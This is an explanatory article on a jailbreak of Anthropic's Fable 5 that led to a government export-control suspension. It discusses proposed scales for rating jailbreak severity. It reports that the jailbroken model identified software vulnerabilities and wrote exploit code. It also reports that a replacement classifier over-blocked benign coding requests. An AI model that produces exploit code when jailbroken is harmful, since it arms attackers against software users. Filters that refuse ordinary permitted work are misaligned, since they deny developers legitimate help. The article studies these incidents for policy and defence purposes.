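Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June with strong safeguards. It released Mythos 5 at the same time, with fewer safeguards, but only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. A report of this reached the government.

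On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. The order also applied inside the United States, including to Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from CNAS, another Washington think tank, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

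The government and Anthropic described the events differently. CNAS reports that the government issued the order after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access, and that the administration said the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the order gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

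Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in later tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models that Anthropic lists for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. However, the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably benign, to leave a margin for error.

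A shop's agent that ran on Fable 5 would have stopped working on 12 June unless the shop had another model ready, even if the shop had met every requirement on its checklist and resisted every test attack. For these shops, the withdrawal was the kind of shared failure that the insurer should worry about, although a government order caused it rather than an attack.

### Scoring a jailbreak

On 2 July Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Scorers add up a jailbreak's scores for capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The total gives a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. They could raise it, for example, if a narrow jailbreak revealed a serious unknown flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0.

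*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes some of the published examples. In one, a jailbreak gets the model to produce an example of SQL injection, an old attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form. Common tutorials contain similar examples, so the attacker gains nothing new. The capability score is therefore zero, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Without the stopping rule, the jailbreak might have scored well above zero, since a tutorial example is probably easy to obtain and use.

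At the other extreme, a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, because it is broad, easy to find and presumably easy to use. If only a trusted researcher knew the prompt and kept it confidential, it would score zero for discoverability and its total would fall. A leak could therefore make the jailbreak more severe overnight without any change to the model.

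Other companies' releases can also lower a jailbreak's score, just as newer scanners did in the Log4Shell example. Once attackers could download GLM-5.3, a jailbreak that got another model to do the same things added less to what they could already do, so it should now score lower for capability gain. The lower score makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it doesn't mean that anybody is safer, because attackers have more options than before.

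In an August 2025 edition of its template, METR (2025) applied a similar comparison to model security, excusing developers from some duties to protect a model's weights if a more capable open-weight model was already on the market. Theft would then do less additional harm, but one company's weakly protected release would also lower the standard for others.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. That rating depends on whether other models could do the same. Anthropic both designed the scale and ran the comparison. If further prompting could have produced more serious results with the technique, the rating would be too low.

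### Whether any jailbreak counts as a failure

Because the order gave no details, outsiders can't tell whether officials considered any jailbreak unacceptable or thought this one was especially dangerous. Officials could reasonably act before anyone knew how dangerous it was. If they saw a 1% chance that the technique would lead to $10 billion in damage, the expected loss was $100 million. They could also reverse a suspension more easily than recover a stolen exploit. But they would have had to weigh this against the harm a suspension would do to everyone who relied on the model, including people who used it to defend software.

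Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to a model's recall, and that recalling every developer's models on those grounds would essentially halt new releases. CNAS gives some support for this. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning that it worked across many kinds of request. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and extended it to longer tasks within days.

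A buyer also can't use a rule against all jailbreaks to tell which model is safer if no model can pass it. In results from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported that attackers seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of success per attempt against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Both models would fail a test that allowed no successes, although attacks on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded about four times as often.

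Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so it did not object to government intervention in general.

Critics of the developers worry about who decides that a jailbreak is minor. Gleave argues in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to researchers who report jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for fixes, and don't guarantee action. A severity scale could make this worse if the company that has to pay for a fix also chooses the score.

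Resilient Cyber raises the same concern and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run the scale. Its author helped found OWASP's competing system, AIVSS, so isn't neutral either. The article also warns against relying too much on a score, citing the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. US agencies used CVSS for years to set deadlines for fixing flaws, but the score doesn't show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to them. The government has since switched to an approach that considers such facts.

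Developers are still working on common scales. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. FAR.AI has combined a measurement with a checklist by publishing *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates what an attack costs, alongside a minimum standard made up of safeguards that some developers already use. A developer could meet that standard and still have a model that is cheap to break, but the leaderboard would show this.

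CNAS proposes that the government judge each jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it works in long tasks as well as single exchanges, how dangerous the resulting information is, and how many people could obtain the technique. Depending on the assessment, the response could range from a patch to a shutdown. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce the jailbreak themselves and try it on other companies' models. In June, they could have checked whether Haiku 4.5 produced the same exploit before the government decided what to do about Fable 5.
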